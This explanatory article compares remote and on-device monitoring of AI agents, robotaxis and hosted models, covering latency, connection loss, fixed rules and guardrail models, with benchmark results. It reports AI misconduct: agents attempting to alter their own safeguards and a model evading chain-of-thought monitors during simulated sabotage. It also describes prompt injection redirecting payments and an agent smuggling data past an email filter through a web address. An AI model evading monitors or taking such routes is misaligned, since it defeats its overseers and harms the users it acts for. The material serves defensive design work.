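# Remote and on-device monitoring of AI systems: security and loss of connection

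## What is monitored, from where, and over what link

Monitoring an AI system means checking its inputs, outputs or planned actions, usually with some means of stopping the system. This matters more now that AI systems can operate phone apps, drive taxis and fly some drones as well as answer questions. A company or regulator can monitor such a system from elsewhere over a communication link, or put the checks on the device itself, as fixed rules or as a small model that runs beside the system. Remote monitoring depends on a connection that can drop out or come under attack, while on-device monitoring depends on a machine that somebody else may control and on rules that may be out of date. The same choice arises for the chips that run large AI models, where monitoring means checking the computations they perform.

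Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to make a bank transfer to a friend whose number is in a WhatsApp message. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), a paper on a safety model small enough to run on a phone, describes a similar transfer in nine steps. The assistant finds the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. One possible cause is prompt injection, such as an advertisement on the screen containing instructions planted for the assistant to follow. At step 8, the assistant presses Send, which in some apps makes the payment and in others only opens a confirmation screen. At step 9, it presses Confirm, and the money goes to a stranger.

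### The parts of a monitoring arrangement

The assistant is the monitored system here, and the simplest thing to check is its input. *SeerGuard* (2026), a safety framework for phone agents, first filters the user's instruction, before the agent touches the phone. This filter rejects an order to forward all verification codes to some number. It would pass "Pay my friend", and should, since the request is harmless and the trouble only starts at step 6. SeerGuard therefore also checks each action the agent proposes. Checking the text the assistant writes back to the user would help very little, because the closing message may well be "I've paid your friend" when the money went elsewhere.

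The last thing to monitor is resource use. *RATION* (2026), a method for limiting what agents do with their tools, keeps running totals and checks each new call against them, so ten small transfers can together reach a limit that none would reach alone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists several things that large AI providers already record for each request, including the number of tokens (word fragments) processed, the caller's identity and the region that served the request.

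How well a monitor judges depends heavily on how much information it receives. Zhang and colleagues' model receives the user's request, a screenshot, the phone's machine-readable description of the buttons and fields on the screen, up to three earlier steps, and running notes on what the user has authorized. It does not receive the assistant's prompt or reasoning. The notes keep the number from step 2, which has dropped out of the recent history by step 9. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of the notes on 35 pairs of cases in which the assistant took the same action, once with the user's authorization and once without. The model judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs with the full notes, but in only 7 without the record of authorization. A score of 22 out of 35 is modest, but the gap shows that the screen alone is often not enough to tell whether a payment is the right one.

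A fixed rule, a guardrail model or a person can judge what the monitored system does. A fixed rule, such as a limit of 500 euros per transfer, is fast and predictable, but it misses a transfer below the limit to the wrong recipient. A guardrail model, which is a separate model that judges the monitored system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions, can compare the recipient with the request, though it will sometimes be wrong. A person who is paying attention can make the same comparison. OpenAI reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, its coding agent, had given blanket approval to every command that begins with "python". It says that people approve things they don't understand because of fatigue and lack of expertise.

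A judgement can stop an action only if it is carried out by an enforcement point, the component that can prevent the action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking agents as they run, distinguishes enforcement from observation alone because enforcement controls whether an operation goes ahead. The judge and the enforcement point can be on different machines. In Google's Computer Use tool, which developers use to build agents that operate browsers and phones, a safety system on Google's side can mark a proposed action as needing the user's confirmation. The developer's code then has to ask the user and hold the action until the user confirms. If the developer hasn't written that code, the agent will carry out the marked action, such as pressing Send, without confirmation.

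Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that where enforcement happens determines which operations are visible and which effects can be blocked. In their example, a mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. It can validate that permission correctly and still deliver to the wrong person, because nobody passed on the limit on recipients. Similarly, a bank can refuse any transfer, and no trick on the phone can bypass that refusal, but the bank does not receive the WhatsApp message.

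### Before the action or after it

Checking an action before it runs means delaying it until the check finishes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor intercepts and suspends the proposed step, then works out the state it would produce. If that state breaks the policy, the monitor blocks the step and sends the agent an explanation; otherwise the step runs and the monitor updates its record. Security engineers call a component that does this reliably a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, defines a reference monitor as trusted, impossible to bypass and able to abort any event that violates the policy. The second condition is demanding, because a check built into the banking app fails it if the assistant can open the bank's website instead.

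The choice of which step to check also matters. Google's sample instructions for developers tell the agent to fill in the recipient and the amount, then stop for confirmation before the final "Send". Zhang and colleagues count a block before step 6 as an error, because the user wanted the bank app opened. They allow a block from step 6, the first action that no reasonable reading of the request explains, and require one by step 9.

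Zhang and colleagues measured a median of 4.7 seconds per judgement for the fastest version of their model on a phone processor, and 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that they queried over the internet. Over nine steps, waiting for either would add more than 40 seconds to a transfer that a person could make in less time. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes checks that hold the agent back and checks that run in parallel while the agent carries on. It recommends parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work, but with a parallel check the transfer may go through before the monitor reaches a judgement. The guide also warns that checks on input cover only the first agent in a chain, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the outside effect, in this case the payment.

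Reviewing an action afterward doesn't delay it. It can also reveal patterns that a step-by-step check would miss, such as the same unfamiliar account appearing in many users' transfers. But it can't prevent the first loss, only later ones. A bank may be able to recover a payment, but Zhou and Zhang note that nobody can recall information once a recipient has it. The reviewer also has to trust the log. Ansari treats verification, which provides assurance that the monitoring evidence is true, as a separate function.

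### Four places to put the monitor

The cheapest place is inside the assistant's own program, as a function that runs before each tap. A monitor there can have everything in view, including the assistant's prompt and whatever reasoning the program can read, and it needs no link of its own. Its weakness is that it shares a trust domain with the assistant: a single compromise could bring both under an attacker's control. A crash or a careless update can take out both as well. Google's sample rule about stopping before "Send" is weaker still, because it is text in the model's instructions, and the model that has to obey it is the same one that a planted advertisement is trying to redirect. (Google's separate safety system does not have this defect.)

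The monitor can instead run on the same phone in a separate trust domain, for example as part of the operating system. Codex takes a similar approach on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces a sandbox that limits which files the agent can touch, and the agent has no network access by default. A monitor at this level on a phone would receive the screen and each proposed tap, though perhaps not the assistant's reasoning. It depends on the operating system being sound and on the phone having spare memory and battery. The fastest version of Zhang and colleagues' model uses 3.67 gibibytes of memory while running. A hijacked assistant cannot simply switch such a monitor off, but whoever controls the operating system can, and that includes malware with deep enough access and, on many phones, a determined owner. Running a guardrail model in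 a second app provides very little separation if the assistant has permission to close that app.

The monitor can run on a nearby machine, such as a home hub or an office gateway, instead of on the phone, without sending the user's screens across the internet. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) puts the hardware at roughly 50 to 200 dollars and estimates that a small language model on it would take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to respond. These are design estimates, and the paper reports no end-to-end measurements to support them. The hub receives only what the phone sends it. It keeps working through an internet outage, but monitoring stops if the power fails, something interferes with the Wi-Fi, or the user leaves the building. If the phone switches to mobile data, the assistant can still reach the bank while the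 hub receives nothing.

A distant server can run much larger models, and its operator can change the rules for every user at once. It can also compare one user's transfer with thousands of others. But it depends on every link between the phone and the data centre, and every screen it inspects has to leave the phone. Rüb and Gerhards put the network delay for small devices that rely on a cloud model at 100 milliseconds to a second, and expect such a device to fall back on basic safety reflexes when the connection fails. The monitor stops working if the server goes down or an attacker blocks its traffic. Distance protects the server from malware on the phone, but a compromised phone can still send it false evidence, such as a screenshot with the friend's name on it when the assistant is paying someone else.

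### Reports out, commands in

Over the link to a remote monitor, the phone sends reports (screens, proposed actions and logs) and receives commands or permissions, such as "block this", "carry on" or "you may pay this account". Either direction can fail while the other still works.

If the reports stop, the server can still order the assistant to halt, but it has no information showing that the recipient changed at step 6. If messages to the phone fail instead, the server receives the wrong recipient at step 6 and issues a block, but the block does not reach the phone before step 9. The assistant will then stall if the designer set the enforcement point to require approval before each payment. If the enforcement point allows any payment that isn't blocked, the assistant will pay, and the operator will have a complete record of the payment but will not have stopped it.

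A command can arrive and still be too late. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's permission does not cancel a request it has already submitted, and that only the service that received the request, here the bank, can still prevent the effect.

The phone's connection to the monitor is also separate from its connection to the bank. With no signal, the assistant cannot pay anyone, so a complete outage is fairly harmless in this example. A partial outage is dangerous if the phone can reach the bank but not the monitor. For a car or a drone, even a complete outage is dangerous, because the vehicle keeps moving without a connection.

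### When no answer comes

A system that cannot reach its monitor is fail-open if it carries on and fail-closed if it stops or refuses to act. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends failing closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable, in a passage about authorized cybersecurity work, where a wrong action can do a lot of damage. Failing closed also looks like an easy choice for the transfer, since a late payment usually costs little. The choice is harder if the payment is a deposit due at midnight, and harder still if the system controls a machine in motion.

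Either policy needs a way to detect lost contact. Silence isn't enough, because a monitor with nothing to report is silent too. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence is treated as a sign of failure. If the phone sends one every ten seconds and the server raises the alarm after three misses, about half a minute can pass before anyone knows. At five seconds a step, that is long enough to get from step 6 to step 9. A shorter interval shortens this delay but produces more false alarms. A heartbeat also proves only that the component sending it is running, so the guardrail model beside it may have crashed even if heartbeats still arrive.

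Three different events can produce the same missing answer, and they call for different responses.

The link may be down because the phone is in a tunnel or a mast has failed. Nobody timed such an outage, and it often cuts the phone off from the bank as well.

An attacker who interferes with the link can choose when to do it, and can block the monitor's traffic while leaving the bank's alone. This lets the payment through unchecked if the assistant fails open, and stops the user from paying anybody if it fails closed. An attacker who can forge or alter messages may instead let the heartbeat continue and change a "block" to an "allow", which is why Rüb and Gerhards want encryption on the command stream and proof of the device's identity and condition.

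A remote monitor can be too slow even when the link works. Zhang and colleagues measured a median response time of 25.4 seconds for Kimi-K2.6, a larger model that they also queried over the internet. A ten-second limit would cut off more than half of its verdicts even if every connection worked. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a feature in which a second agent reviews Codex's riskier requests. The feature distinguishes timeouts from refusals, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove that the action is unsafe. The action still lacks approval, and the timeout does not prove that it is safe either.

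If the assistant submits the transfer and the bank is slow to respond, the money may or may not have gone through, and a second attempt could pay twice. Banks and other services can guard against this with an identifier that stays the same across attempts. Zhou and Zhang warn that an AI agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as splitting the payment or using a different app, and then the identifiers no longer match. They propose that the system record the request as unresolved until it can check the outcome with the service.

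Designers have taken three approaches to where the decision is made. In remote judgement, a server or a person elsewhere decides. They can draw on more computing power and a wider view, and whoever holds the phone can't interfere with them, but this approach depends on the link. In on-device judgement, the phone both makes and enforces the decision. This is private and works without a network, but it is vulnerable to anyone who controls the phone. In remote permission with local enforcement, someone elsewhere decides in advance what the assistant may do, and the phone checks that permission at the moment of payment without contacting anyone. The permission is usually signed and expires unless renewed.

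## The case for monitoring from outside the device

A monitor in a data centre keeps running if malware takes over the phone it monitors, or if a bad update crashes the assistant and everything around it. The operator can also duplicate the monitor. Waymo, the robotaxi company, for example, has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and reassigns work when one of them fails. Remote monitoring also helps when the monitored system itself is the source of the interference. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to alter them. Inspecting or altering a monitor is much harder if its code and passwords are on a machine the agents cannot reach.

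A data centre can also run a model far too large for a phone or a car and pass hard cases to a person. OpenAI checks its coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, and people then review what the model marks as suspicious.

A monitor outside the device can also combine reports from many devices. Popa reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026) that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The software in each car works mainly from that car's own sensors. An operator receiving reports from all three could, in principle, learn of the closure from the first car and warn the other two.

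The same operator can change the rules for a whole fleet at once. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a rule that lets local emergency officials declare an area off limits. Manufacturers must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Fixed rules inside the car could not achieve this, because nobody knows in advance where an emergency will happen.

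A company can often send a correction to its whole fleet quickly, but the correction may not solve the problem. A day after the Burlingame incident, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back freeway traffic, and the DMV's order barring Waymo from California's freeways took effect on 11 November. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May that year after similar incidents, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July.

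Finally, a remote monitor keeps a record that the device cannot erase. A hijacked phone can delete its own logs, and a crash can destroy a car's, but neither affects a copy already stored elsewhere. The operator can still withhold that copy. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on replies from seven self-driving companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

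### How long a remote check takes

Suppose an agent is about to delete a customer's file and a remote monitor has to approve the deletion first. The enforcement point holds the action while the device sends the evidence over the link: the file name, the user's request and perhaps the last few steps. At the other end, the request may wait until a model or a person is free. The monitor then judges it and sends an answer back. Before letting the deletion run, the enforcement point checks that the answer is genuine and belongs to this request. The agent waits for the total:

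delay per action = sending time + queueing time + judging time + return time

If the two network journeys take 0.3 seconds in total, there is no queue, and the model needs 2 seconds to judge, the deletion happens 2.3 seconds late. Few users would mind that once, but over a task of 1,000 actions the delay comes to about 38 minutes. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, a paper critical of separate monitors, points out that even a checking layer that takes 10 milliseconds per action adds 10 seconds to a 1,000-action task, and that each further layer adds more.

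Queueing time is the hardest part to predict, because requests can arrive all at once. For example, 70 people who each need 30 seconds to answer a question can handle 140 questions a minute, which is plenty if the questions are spread out. But if a power cut makes 1,000 machines send a question at the same moment, the last machine waits about seven minutes for an answer, however good the network is.

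Reviewing actions afterward avoids all this waiting, but the agent carries on in the meantime:

window = time to detect the problem + time to deliver the stop

Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds, and the monitor takes 8 seconds to recognise a harmful action and another 2 seconds to get a stop command to the enforcement point. The agent will take about 5 more actions before the command arrives. Halving the detection time would prevent two of those actions, while halving the delivery time would prevent half an action on average.

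If a stop takes 10 seconds and each step takes 2, the assistant can take five more steps before it stops. Five more web searches would do little harm. But in the bank-transfer example, the phone assistant selected the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirmed the payment at step 9, so the money would leave the account 6 seconds after the mistake, before the stop took effect.

OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents has a much longer window. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate. An agent acting every 2 seconds could take another 900 actions in that time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

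An operator can also combine the two methods, holding only the actions that are hard to undo. If 20 of the 1,000 actions fall into that group, waiting 2.3 seconds for each adds 46 seconds to the task instead of 38 minutes. The monitor reviews the other 980 afterward. This works only if somebody sorts the actions correctly in advance, which is difficult when the effect of a "Send" button varies from app to app.

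### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis are a large working example of remote judgement, with people as the judges. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company blog post, reports that as of 17 February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. The ratio may have changed since then, as the service grew from over 400,000 rides a week to more than half a million on surface streets alone by November.

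One person couldn't watch 43 cars at once. Waymo's agents instead wait for a car to contact them. Waymo described the process in a letter to Senator Markey sent on the same date. The driving software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. The system matches the request with an agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean, while others need a path around an obstacle. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, and is then available for another request.

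The driving software keeps control throughout. It continues driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before one arrives. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then sets off once the road is clear.

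Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake. The closest they come is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a high-speed road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, uses something closer to approval in advance. Its vehicles propose driving choices that may go beyond their pre-approved behaviour, and a person approves one or suggests another. The onboard software must still validate the choice.

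This division of work makes some delay tolerable. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while the full exchange, including the person's time to look and respond, averages "a matter of seconds". Senator Markey's office objects that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds higher than its domestic one. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

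When a stationary car needs advice about the road ahead, an extra fifth of a second matters much less than the several seconds a person abroad needs to respond. The delay would be a serious problem if that person had to brake for a pedestrian. The scene may also change before the advice arrives. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that even if the person's picture was out of date, its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Engineers call a stable state, such as a stop at the roadside, a minimal risk condition.

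An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 is harder to reconcile with these assurances. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights on and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus illegally.

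The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, but the sequence of events shows how remote judgement can fail. The software had stopped the car correctly, and a person's wrong answer set it moving again. Software can check a suggested path against its own sensors, since a cyclist in the way rules the path out. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the software sent the question when it was unsure. Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied old images. A person could misread a picture even with a US licence and current images.

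### Models that run on the provider's servers

A company that hosts an AI model can monitor it without relying on the model to flag problems. Every request and reply passes through the company's machines, so it can inspect both and hold back a reply before the user receives it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists several layers of protection against cyber abuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs safety classifiers (guardrail models) around it, and looks for abuse offline to disrupt the people responsible.

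OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6, an earlier model. These read the numbers inside the model as it processes a request, so they can detect signs of abuse that don't show in the wording of the reply. They need access to the machine running the model, which a host has and an outside observer usually doesn't. OpenAI has strong reasons to add such safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

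None of this works for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, are on the user's own computer. The developer never receives the prompts and replies, so it has nothing to classify or review, and it has no connection to cut. The user could install the same classifiers locally, but could also remove them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so the user's copy includes them. But anyone with the weights and some computing power can train the model further, and Ansari finds that this fine-tuning removes controls of this kind, while controls outside the model can persist.

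Some of those outside controls still work on a downloaded model. If the user runs it on rented servers, the cloud company can verify the customer's identity, keep records and end the service. If it runs on a laptop at home, the bank can still refuse its transfers and the email provider can block its messages. But outside monitors can no longer see the model's inputs and outputs.

Ansari's wider survey found limits to oversight even for hosted models. He examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and found that large providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. But this readiness depends on the company cooperating and its users having low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the resources to defeat oversight. Inspecting individual queries also intrudes on ordinary users'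 privacy far more directly than overseeing a model's training does, and Ansari considers the law on it underdeveloped.

### When the monitor receives only part of the picture

McCann objects to separate monitors mainly because they receive only what the monitored system exposes. In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent takes sensitive data from the database, writes it into a web address and opens that address in the browser. This sends the data outside the company without passing it through the email filter. McCann adds that a log kept by a second system can differ from what happened, for instance because the logging system missed an event.

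He also considers a monitor that covers 99 percent of the routes by which an agent can act. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* actions falls outside the monitor's coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 100 actions and 99.996 percent after 1,000.

The formula is correct, but its result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An agent that makes 1,000 calls through one fully monitored email tool takes no unmonitored actions, whereas an attacker who controls the agent may deliberately seek out the gap in coverage. An unmonitored action also isn't necessarily harmful, so 99.996 percent is not the probability of an accident. Still, the calculation shows that 99 percent coverage is a weak guarantee for an agent that acts thousands of times.

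A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering or acting, faces a related difficulty because it relies on evidence the model produces. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors detecting it. OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, however, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

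McCann's objection therefore holds when a remote monitor receives copies of logs, screens or reasoning while the agent can still act in other ways. It also applies to robotaxi assistance, for a simpler reason. If a car's software doesn't recognise a construction closure, the car sends no request for help, so the person who could have recognised the closure never receives the picture.

The objection need not apply to a remote monitor that must approve each action, and McCann more or less concedes this. He writes that a monitor with the authority and the means to block effects is no longer a monitor but a "governance boundary", so part of the disagreement is about words. The practical issue is whether the agent has any route around the approval. Suppose only a remote server has the bank password, and it makes a transfer only after approving the request. The agent then cannot make a transfer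 by hiding it from the server. Making the server the device's only route to the internet would handle the web address in McCann's example in the same way. The protection works only if no route has been missed. A login left saved in the browser, or a phone that can still send text messages, would bring the problem back.

Requiring approval for every action also doesn't ensure that each approval is correct. McCann relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property (except for trivial properties, which all programs have or none do). No monitor can therefore predict in general whether an agent's code will ever break a policy. The server with the bank password doesn't need to, because it can compare the recipient and amount of a single request with a list. But to judge whether the user wanted the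 payment, the server may depend on a screenshot from a compromised phone. McCann accepts that his preferred design, in which every effect passes through a built-in check, would enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one.

That design also avoids the network. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, timed it on a single computer over 50 runs. The median action took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them, so the checks added no measurable delay. They were simple permission checks, and no model judged what the user meant. If the same check ran on a server 150 milliseconds away, every action would wait 0.3 seconds for the network round trip, more than a thousand times as long as the action itself took.

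## The case for deciding on the device

A check on the device doesn't have to wait for a network. Rüb and Gerhards estimate that a simple safety reflex, such as stopping a motor that vibrates too much, takes less than a millisecond on a microcontroller (the small, cheap chip inside a thermostat or a pump) and less than 10 milliseconds on a home hub. They expect a network delay of 100 milliseconds to a second. A robotic arm moving at one metre per second travels between 10 centimetres and a metre in that time, compared with one centimetre in 10 milliseconds. These are estimates, but the gap is so wide that the local check would still be much faster even if they were far off.

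The check also works offline. A heating controller can still reject dangerous temperatures during an internet outage, and a phone assistant that deletes photos in flight mode is still monitored.

Privacy is another reason to run the monitor on the device, because a remote monitor has to receive the data it checks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cloud monitor for a phone assistant receives every screen, including payments, private messages and medical records. A cloud monitor for a voice assistant would receive audio from inside the home. Encryption stops outsiders from reading this data in transit, but Rüb and Gerhards note that the provider can still see metadata and patterns of use.

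The privacy argument for a local monitor is much stronger when the assistant also runs locally. If the assistant is a large model on a server, the phone already sends that server every screen, and a local monitor only avoids adding a second recipient. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the monitored assistant was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and is too large for most phones.

A local check also doesn't depend on a distant company. If the provider of a remote monitor closes a user's account, goes out of business or is ordered to cut off a region, an assistant that needs the provider's approval stops working. A temperature limit stored in a boiler still works after the manufacturer shuts down its servers. But the manufacturer may be unable to correct the limit if it is wrong, and someone with access to the boiler may be able to remove it.

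### Fixed rules

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "raise the temperature to 72", meaning Fahrenheit, and the assistant sends 72 to a heating controller that works in Celsius. Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, uses this request to show how a language model can send a well-formed command with the wrong meaning. In Yang's system, the manufacturer lists the commands the device accepts, with the unit, allowed range and required permission for each. A program passes on a command only if the command is on the list, its value is of the right type and within range, and the assistant has permission. If the allowed range were 5 to 30 degrees, the program would refuse 72.

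Rüb and Gerhards propose putting a layer of this kind in the device itself, as hard-coded logic that validates every action before it runs, so that neither a local nor a cloud model could overheat a boiler. *APEXA* (2026), a system that lets language models operate equipment at a synchrotron (a large X-ray source used for research), runs five checks before any command reaches a motor, including checks on the motor's travel limits, speed and running time. The checks run in the server that controls the motors, and the developers tested them with four models from three companies to confirm that they work whichever model issues the commands.

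Persuasive text has no effect on a fixed rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the language model picks an action from a fixed list, and a separate program containing no language model allows or denies it. A planted message can change which action the model picks, but not the rules the program applies. This holds only if the program is correct and every action passes through it. The program also can't stop a harmful action that its rules allow. An attacker could still get the assistant to heat an empty house to 29 degrees all August, because each command is within the permitted range.

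Yang tested the approach on a smart lamp. Five language models received adversarial prompts and produced a total of 675 commands. In the test of commands that exceeded the assistant's permissions, the checks rejected all 138 attempts to reboot the lamp because the assistant wasn't allowed to reboot it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, has no permissions at this level and let all 138 through.

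The checks did less well against prompt injection, rejecting 125 of 160 commands, or 78 percent. In nearly all of these cases, the model had copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. A rule can limit a label's length and characters, but it can't check whether the user wanted that label. Yang's first version had no limits on text and caught only 30 percent of injections in an earlier run. Yang added the limits after that run, so the 78 percent is partly a score on a test Yang had already used to revise the rules.

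The checks added almost no delay. A command and its reply took a median of 15.60 milliseconds with them and 15.59 on a comparable system without them. However, the checks run on a nearby computer. This keeps the software on the lamp very small, at 27.6 kilobytes of storage, but by default the lamp accepts any command that reaches it.

Many of the requirements that companies place on agents can be written as fixed rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents and found that fixed rules could enforce 74 percent of them. Of those, 95 percent needed only simple checks, mostly on the values an agent passes to a tool. For example, a program can check the booking to stop an airline agent from cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken. When such requirements appeared only in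 the agent's instructions, agents broke them in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Fixed checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a clear refusal led them to try a safe alternative.

But these agents had a narrow job and a limited set of tools. A phone assistant can open any app, and nobody has a complete list of what it should and shouldn't do there. Even for the specialised agents, fixed rules could not cover about a quarter of the requirements.

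### Models that judge context

It is hard to write a rule for the bank transfer to a friend. A spending limit doesn't take the recipient into account, and a list of approved recipients blocks the first payment to a new friend. To judge the transfer, a monitor has to match the number in the WhatsApp message to the recipient in the bank app, and distinguish the user's instructions from those in an advertisement.

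A guardrail model can do this and can also recognise a fake login page or an abusive message. But Hong and colleagues point out that such models make a violation less likely without ruling it out. A guardrail model also reads the same screen as the assistant, so text that misleads the assistant may mislead the guardrail model too.

*Parallax* (2026) combines the two approaches. Fixed rules decide most cases, because the type of action and its target are usually enough. A classifier and a separate language model handle cases that need context, and the user decides whatever remains unresolved. *Parallax* argues that an injection that fools the language model is unlikely to fool the pattern-matching rules and the classifier as well. That is reasonable when all of them can judge the action, but a spending limit would allow a small transfer to the wrong person, so an attacker would have to fool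 only the classifier and the language model.

### How MobileGrail works

The main objection to on-device monitoring is that a model small enough for a phone will judge worse than one in a data centre. Zhang and colleagues compared their phone-sized guardrail model, MobileGrail, with several much larger models on the same test. They built MobileGrail on Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters.

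MobileGrail relies on the request, the screen, the last few steps and its running notes, which it rewrites at every step. One field in the notes records what the user authorized, including details the assistant has looked up, such as the friend's phone number, and where they came from. Another records instructions and actions the user did not authorize. In one example, the user asks the assistant to check a colleague's invitation against the details in an email, which also contains an instruction to revoke the invitation. MobileGrail records the details as part of the task and the instruction as unauthorized.

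The notes also list completed operations. If the user asked the assistant to back up some photos before deleting them, the monitor needs to know that the backup has finished. If the user asked the assistant to send a report once, the monitor can tell from the list that a second attempt would exceed the request.

MobileGrail then gives each proposed action two labels. "Unsafe" means the action would itself be a violation, while "block" means the monitor should stop it. In the transfer example, the monitor may block steps 6 to 8 but doesn't have to. Those steps still count as safe because no money moves until step 9. Zhang and colleagues also accept "unsafe" for Send at step 8, since the screen doesn't show in advance whether Send will complete the payment.

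With a single label, the only way to make a monitor intervene earlier is to mark earlier steps as unsafe, which teaches it to block ordinary actions. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in MobileRisk, an older test for phone monitors. In a task to free up storage, MobileRisk places the danger at the step where the assistant taps "Show all items", 21 steps before it confirms any deletion.

To train MobileGrail, Zhang and colleagues built an environment of 32 apps, 22 of them imitations of services such as banking, shopping and email. The software behind the apps records the effect of every action, which identifies the exact step that sent money or shared a file. Other AI models invented attacks and carried them out in this environment. The training set contained 21,605 steps from 2,239 tasks.

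Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash acted as the teacher. For each step, it wrote the notes, an explanation and both labels. Its long instructions included rules for particular apps and many worked examples. MobileGrail learned to produce the same output from a much shorter prompt, so it had to pick up the app-specific knowledge during training.

Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, to improve the model's timing. The model gained two points for blocking the step that would commit a violation and lost two for allowing it. It lost one point for blocking before there were grounds to intervene. Once there were grounds, it could either block or allow until the violating step. A separate reward covered the "unsafe" label.

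### How well it judges

The test, MobileVeto, contains 210 tasks in which the assistant does something unsafe, each paired with a harmless version of the same operation. In most harmless versions, the user authorizes the operation. Some unsafe tasks contain more than one violation, so there are 290 violations in total. Payments in the imitation apps go through, remote commands unlock a simulated car, and fake websites copy the layout and branding of real ones.

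In the table, a monitor intercepts a violation if it labels the step that commits the violation unsafe and blocks that step. It lets the violation through if it allows the step. "Stopped too early" is the share of violations for which the monitor intervened before it had sufficient grounds, and the last column is the share of harmless tasks that it blocked at least once.

| Monitor | Violations intercepted | Violations let through | Stopped too early | Harmless tasks interrupted |
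|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (the teacher) | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7% | 11.7% | 35.2% | 17.1% |
| OS-Sentinel, running on Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 22.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B before MobileGrail training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail with reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
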